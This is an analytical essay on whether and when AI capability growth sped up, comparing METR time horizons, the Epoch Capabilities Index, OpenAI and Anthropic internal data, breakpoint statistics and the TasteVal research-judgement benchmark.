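METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, uses a new set of tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some of these tasks would take people far longer than any in the original suite, and some are more open-ended. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by the news site The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

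If a working week is 40 hours, GPT-6 Astra can be compared with the same trends. OpenAI began releasing it on 3 September 2026, 556 days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. By that date, the horizon would have reached 6 hours at the seven-month rate, 24 hours at the four-month rate and 76 hours at the 89-day rate. From Claude Opus 4.6 to GPT-6 Astra, the horizon would have doubled about every 121 days. This comparison combines results from two suites and relies on a rounded, second-hand figure, so it can't distinguish a doubling time of 110 days from one of 122. But the seven-month projection is too low by a factor of more than six.

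The update also covers work that a program can't score. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results don't contradict the fast trend, which concerns tasks with checkable answers, but they limit what the trend can be used to predict.

### Research tasks inside OpenAI

Developers' records of their own work are a check that doesn't depend on METR's tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October 2026, the share of research tasks that coding agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

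We can roughly estimate time horizons from these figures by assuming each group of tasks sits at the middle of its range on a log scale (2.8 and 5.7 hours) and fitting METR's S-shaped curve to both success rates. The 50% horizon is then about 51 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling about every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 to 16 minutes, but this estimate extends the curve far below two hours, where these figures contain no data.

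Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly than METR's chart implies. He puts it at about 16 minutes, after allowing for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and Google's at about 9 minutes. Estimates based on METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Naam finds that this gap has been widening, whereas a constant gap would not affect the growth rate.

OpenAI's staff choose which tasks to give the agents, and OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed the mix as the models improved, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for code that serves finished models to users, so if researchers moved on to harder work, the success rates understate how much the agents improved. Even so, seven months of data from one company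 are a reason to doubt that the fast growth at high reliability carries over from benchmarks to ordinary research.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index and Anthropic's version of it

The ECI can track models beyond the 16-hour ceiling of METR's revised suite. Its frontier has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. The same Russian report gives OpenAI's figure from an internal version of the index, 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, puts GPT-6 Astra at 166. GPT-5 scored 150 thirteen months earlier, so the latest scores suggest a similar pace of about 15 points a year.

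Naam cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. Under that rule, the 8.3 points a year before April 2024 would be a doubling every 220 days, 14 points a year a doubling every 130 days, and 16.4 points a year a doubling every 111 days. The index shows the faster rate continuing through September 2026, perhaps with a slight increase. The rule comes from models that METR tested, so the match with METR's doubling times is not independent evidence. The index shows no slowdown with or without the rule.

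Anthropic's own index shows a further speed-up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal data, including results for unreleased models. The index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The earlier period began around the time of the claimed 2024 break, so this increase would come on top of that break. METR's broader estimate for well-defined tasks is a factor of about two (range 1.3 to 3).

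Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who wrote that the report "is missing too much". METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify. It also warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later acceleration. The cause is also disputed. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power was not responsible and attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that spending and other inputs explain much of it, and adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with the frontier.

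It is also uncertain whether the change was a one-time jump, a faster growth rate, or both. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with no change in growth rate, but argues that the unreleased models rule this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart without the smaller Sonnet models and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, matched the data quite well. On that reading, part of the 1.9-fold speed-up is a one-off gain.

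## Dating the breaks to AlexNet, AlphaGo and reasoning models

A fitted break comes with a date, and people look for an important event near it. For the breaks in this dispute, the usual candidates are AlexNet in 2012, AlphaGo in 2015 and OpenAI's first reasoning models in 2024. But an event can fall near a break without causing it. Both may result from an earlier change, such as cheaper chips. Timing helps to test whether the event caused the break, because a cause has to come first. If it did, the break should also be larger among systems the event could have influenced than among those it couldn't.

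### AlexNet

Lohn and Musser give the usual account, in which AlexNet's release sparked interest in deep learning and the compute used for top models then began to grow much faster. This is plausible because AlexNet clearly beat older methods in an image-recognition competition after less than a week of training on two GPUs. The result was good evidence that larger networks were worth the compute, and it gave researchers and companies a reason to spend more on chips.

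The timing fits AlexNet less well. The compute data are consistent with fast growth starting anywhere from 2010 to 2012. Compute was already doubling about every 8 months in the two years before AlexNet, and about every 6 months in the two years after. Growth before AlexNet should have been slow if AlexNet had started the fast growth.

AlexNet's methods were not new either. Epoch AI traces the case for training large models on GPUs to a 2005 paper. By 2006, researchers were using GPUs to train convolutional networks, the same type as AlexNet. By 2009, a team had used GPUs to train a network with 100 million parameters. Some networks from 2010 had up to nine hidden layers, compared with AlexNet's eight.

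Epoch AI considers training large models on GPUs to have been common by 2010, while OpenAI says that using GPUs for machine learning was uncommon before 2012. Both could be right if a few laboratories trained the largest networks on GPUs while most of the field did not use them, in which case AlexNet spread an existing practice.

According to Epoch AI, leading speech recognition researchers had turned to deep learning by early 2012. AlexNet can't have persuaded them, because it didn't win the ImageNet competition until September of that year. Speech and image recognition changed course separately within a few years of each other, so they probably had a common cause, and affordable GPUs are the obvious candidate.

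AlexNet may still have kept the growth going. Moving from ordinary processors to GPUs gives a one-time gain. If compute doubles every 5.7 months, chips ten times as fast provide only about 19 months of growth. After that, researchers needed more chips and larger budgets every year, and AlexNet's success may have helped them get both.

To test this, a historian could compare laboratories that had similar equipment in 2012. If those that took up AlexNet's methods expanded much sooner than the others, AlexNet probably influenced spending. Grant applications and purchase records could show the reasons more directly. The compute datasets contain one total per model, so they don't show why a laboratory bought its chips.

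### AlphaGo

Epoch AI dates the start of the large-scale trend to AlphaGo in late 2015. AlphaGo is in the large-scale group because it used an unusually large amount of compute for its time, and the group's start date is the date of its first member. AlphaGo would therefore mark the start of the era whether or not it influenced any other system.

AlphaGo also came too late to explain the start of the trend. DeepMind published it in January 2016, while Epoch AI's large-scale period begins in September 2015. AlphaGo's success could have encouraged later projects, but it can't explain why DeepMind used so much compute to train AlphaGo itself. In Epoch AI's newer estimates, most of the jump in record compute came even earlier, in 2014.

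Epoch AI suggests that large corporations broke the old trend because they had larger budgets. This explanation is better because it applies to AlphaGo as well as the systems that followed. If it is right, compute should have jumped for company systems but not for university ones.

The regular-scale trend continued unchanged after 2015, but this is weak support because Epoch AI had removed the largest systems from it. A fairer test would group systems by who paid for them before comparing their compute.

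Libratus, a poker program from Carnegie Mellon University, is one of the systems that could reasonably go in either group. It shows that a university could also get close to the large-scale range, at least in games.

Companies may have spent more on training because earlier results had impressed them, or because better methods let them use many chips at once. If the methods were the main reason, the jump should have come first in work that is easy to divide between machines, such as Go, where a program can play thousands of games against itself in parallel. Training one large language model is harder to divide because the chips have to keep exchanging results. The order in which fields reached the large scale could therefore help separate the two explanations, but there are too few early systems to settle it.

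### The horizon break and the first reasoning models

OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini on 12 September 2024, or 2024.70 as a decimal year. The break in METR's horizons usually comes out earlier. This is the spread of breakpoints from thousands of refits on the forum LessWrong, each of which dropped a random fifth of the record-setting models:

| Percentile | Breakpoint | Approximate date |
|---|---|---|
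| 5th | 2023.00 | 1 January 2023 |
| 25th | 2024.14 | 21 February 2024 |
| 50th | 2024.31 | 23 April 2024 |
| 75th | 2024.35 | 7 May 2024 |
| 95th | 2024.36 | 11 May 2024 |

All of these dates are at least four months before o1-preview.

Epoch AI also dates the break in the ECI to before o1-preview's release. Its estimate is 8 April 2024, with a 90% interval from 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024, which ends about three weeks before the release. The exception is Epoch AI's date for the horizon break, October 2024, which falls after the release.

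The early dates led forum commenters to look for other causes:

- **Human feedback.** Developers train models on people's ratings of their answers. OpenAI had already done this with InstructGPT in 2022, about two years before the break.
- **A secret technique.** The author of the refits thought this unlikely, because a method important enough to change the trend permanently would have become common knowledge.
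- **Earlier reinforcement learning on code.** Developers may have rewarded models for passing software tests before they trained any model to reason at length. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, was unusually good at software engineering, which made people suspect this at the time.
- **Better training data.** Developers may have cleaned their data or included more software engineering.

Reinforcement learning on code is the strongest of these alternatives. It explains why some models without long reasoning also seem to be on the faster trend, and METR's tasks are mostly software tasks. One commenter noted that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and its October 2024 update kept up with o1 on such work. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out two months after the median breakpoint, so the timing doesn't fit perfectly here either. Another commenter pointed to GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method published in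 2024, but a published method takes time to reach released models. The data explanation is hard to test because developers rarely disclose their training data.

### How a jump can make a break look too early

A breakpoint before o1's release doesn't rule out o1 as the cause, because the fits behind these dates force the two trend lines to meet at the breakpoint. If a new kind of model raises both the level of a series and its growth rate, the lines should meet before the model's release.

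As an illustration, with invented numbers, suppose a series rises by 1 unit a year. At t = 0.7 it jumps by 0.8 units, and from then on it rises by 3 units a year. If the series starts at zero, the lines are

before the jump: y = t
after the jump: y = 1.5 + 3(t − 0.7) = 3t − 0.6

The two lines cross where t = 3t − 0.6, so t = 0.3. If t counts years from the start of 2024, the lines cross in April, when nothing happened to the series, and the jump comes in September, when OpenAI released o1-preview.

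A least-squares fit doesn't put the bend exactly at the crossing, because the points between 0.3 and 0.7 are still on the slow line. For evenly spaced points without noise, the best bend comes before the jump by

J × a / (2J + D × a) years

where J is the size of the jump, D is the increase in yearly growth and a is the number of years of data after the jump. With two years of data, this puts the bend in the illustration at t = 0.41, and more data would move it towards 0.3. The fitted date is too early in either case.

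Epoch AI's split by model type allows for a jump, so it offers a check on how large the effect might be. In its September 2026 data, the reasoning line is 4.7 ECI points above the other line on the day of o1-preview's release and rises 7.8 points a year faster. The lines cross in early February 2024 when extended backwards. With 1.74 years of data after the jump, the formula puts the bend in early May 2024.

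A jump in September 2024 would therefore put the break around spring 2024 if the two lines described the data well. This removes the main objection to reasoning models as the cause but doesn't show that they were, because faster growth that really began in spring would produce a similar date.

### Separating reasoning from everything else that changed

Epoch AI cautions that the split between reasoning models and others isn't clean. Within a few months, developers began using more computation to run their models, training them with more reinforcement learning and having them write out long reasoning. A model with one of these features often has the others too, so the trend lines can't show which feature mattered.

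The labels also become less informative over time. Epoch AI counts every model released after GPT-4.5 (February 2025) as a reasoning model, so from then on, splitting models by type is the same as splitting them by date.

The slower line's slope of 6 points a year also depends heavily on GPT-4. Without it, a least-squares line through the other nine models rises by 10.8 points a year. Those models run from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to GPT-4.5 a year later, so models without reasoning were already improving quickly during 2024. Compared with this line, reasoning models improved only about 1.3 times as fast, rather than more than twice as fast. However, the line may be too steep because it begins at the end of the pause after GPT-4.

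Comparing closely related models is a more direct test because much less differs between them. The ECI scores below come from the same Epoch AI data.

| Without long reasoning | With long reasoning | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024: 133.1 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025: 139.7 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct, July 2025: 139.0 | Qwen3-235B Thinking, July 2025: 144.8 | 5.7 |
| Kimi K2, July 2025: 140.6 | Kimi K2 Thinking, November 2025: 146.1 | 5.5 |
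| Gemini 2.0 Flash, December 2024: 135.2 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, January 2025: 136.2 | 1.0 |

In three of the four pairs, the reasoning version gained slightly more than the 4.7-point jump between the trend lines. This is good evidence that reasoning training can cause a jump of that size, although developers may have made other improvements at the same time, especially in the four months between the two Kimi models. The pairs are much weaker evidence about the growth rate, because a method could raise every model by 6 points without changing the pace of later progress.

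To learn about the growth rate, researchers would have to spend several years tracking models that answer directly. GPT-5.5 Instant, which OpenAI designed for quick replies, scored 143.6 in May 2026, only 6 points more than GPT-4.5 had scored 14 months earlier. The full GPT-5.5 scored 158.7. If the Instant and full versions differed only in how much they reasoned, most of the recent growth would depend on reasoning. But the Instant version may also be smaller, and developers have had little reason to put their best work into models that don't reason.

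The cleanest experiment would be to run each year's best models on the same tasks with reasoning switched on and off. If horizons grew at the old rate without reasoning and faster with it, that would be strong evidence that reasoning caused the speedup. If growth sped up in both conditions, better data or reinforcement learning would be a more likely cause. However, a model trained to reason in writing may do unusually badly when it can't, which would lead researchers to overestimate how much reasoning contributed.

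### A later break in research judgement

A break need not be tied to a famous event. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) report a break in December 2025, using a benchmark for experimental research taste, meaning the ability to design good experiments and draw the right conclusions from them.

Jaffe and Sherburn's benchmark has eight AI research tasks, such as choosing data to train a language model. The model under test proposes experiments, and a separate coding agent, the same one in every run, carries them out on a single H100 chip. This separates the model's judgement from its programming skill. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who worked under the same limits, and used the best human attempt on each task as the baseline.

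The main score is the compute multiplier. If the expert needed 20 chip-hours to reach a result and the model needed 10, the multiplier is 2. The multiplier rose from 0.03 for GPT-4 to 2.3 for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026. It doubled every 14.0 months up to December 2025 and every 3.0 months after that.

#### Scanning for the date

Jaffe and Sherburn located the break with a Chow test, which measures how much the fit improves when separate lines replace a single one:

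F = [(RSS₁ − RSS₂) / 2] / [RSS₂ / (n − 4)]

RSS₁ is the sum of squared errors around one line, RSS₂ is the sum around two separate lines, and n is the number of models. The two lines don't have to meet, so the fit can include a jump. They calculated F at every release date with at least three models on each side and chose the date with the largest value. F was largest, at 26.5, on 11 December 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2.

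The largest of many F values will often be high by chance, so the usual tables for the test don't apply. To correct for this, the analysis generated 3,000 artificial series without a break, by adding resampled errors to a single line, and scanned each in the same way. Fewer than one in a thousand had a maximum F value as high as the real data's.

The date of the break is less certain than its existence. Jaffe and Sherburn repeatedly resampled the tasks, and the runs within each task, and searched for the break again each time. It fell at GPT-5.2's release in 48% of the samples and at GPT-5.4's, three months later, in 20%. In most of the rest, it fell at another nearby release.

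Choosing the date from the data also makes the growth rate less certain. With the break fixed at 11 December, the 95% interval for the later doubling time is 2.3 to 4.8 months. Choosing the date separately for each sample widens the interval to 1.7 to 5.0 months, because a different date changes which models belong to the second line. In a least-squares fit to the published multipliers, the doubling time is about 3.0 months if the second line starts at GPT-5.2. It is about 2.2 months if the line starts at GPT-5.4, which scored lower and so makes the line steeper. The fixed-date interval leaves out this uncertainty because it is calculated as if the date had been known in advance.

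#### Whether GPT-5.2 caused it

Jaffe and Sherburn use GPT-5.2 to mark the date and don't claim that it caused the change. There is little reason in the scores to think it did. GPT-5.2 had a multiplier of 0.28, more than twice the 0.12 of Claude Opus 4.5 from the previous month. A technique that first appeared in GPT-5.2 would probably have raised the multiplier of OpenAI's next model too, but GPT-5.4 fell to 0.21, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 0.40 by February 2026.

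The break may also have begun before GPT-5.2. The second line is about 1.5 times as high as the first on 11 December 2025, based on the published multipliers, and the two cross around early October. This roughly agrees with METR's finding of faster growth in Anthropic's internal index from October 2025. The two results aren't fully independent, however, because 6 of the 11 models on TasteVal's second line are Anthropic's.

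How Jaffe and Sherburn measure progress matters more than the exact date of the break. They also scored each model by its final result, regardless of how much compute it used. That score doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, and its largest F value wasn't significant (p = 0.12). Between GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, the final-result score rose only 1.6-fold, while the compute multiplier rose 8-fold. Small improvements can produce this pattern if an expert's progress slows near the end of a run, because a slightly better model then reaches the expert's result in far less time. There is therefore a break in how quickly models reach a good result, but no clear break in the quality of their results.

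TasteVal shows no comparable change when reasoning models arrived. OpenAI's o1 had a multiplier of 0.07, barely above GPT-4o's 0.06, and its final results were slightly worse. Reasoning seems to help newer models, since Claude Opus 5 did better on TasteVal each time Jaffe and Sherburn let it think longer. If reasoning models caused the 2024 break in benchmark scores and software tasks, their effect on research judgement was much smaller or came more than a year later.

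The 3.0-month rate may not apply to research in general, because programs can score every TasteVal task quickly and someone else has already chosen the problem. Jaffe and Sherburn found no component new to the literature in the 540 submissions they classified, and they warn that progress could slow if further gains require original ideas.
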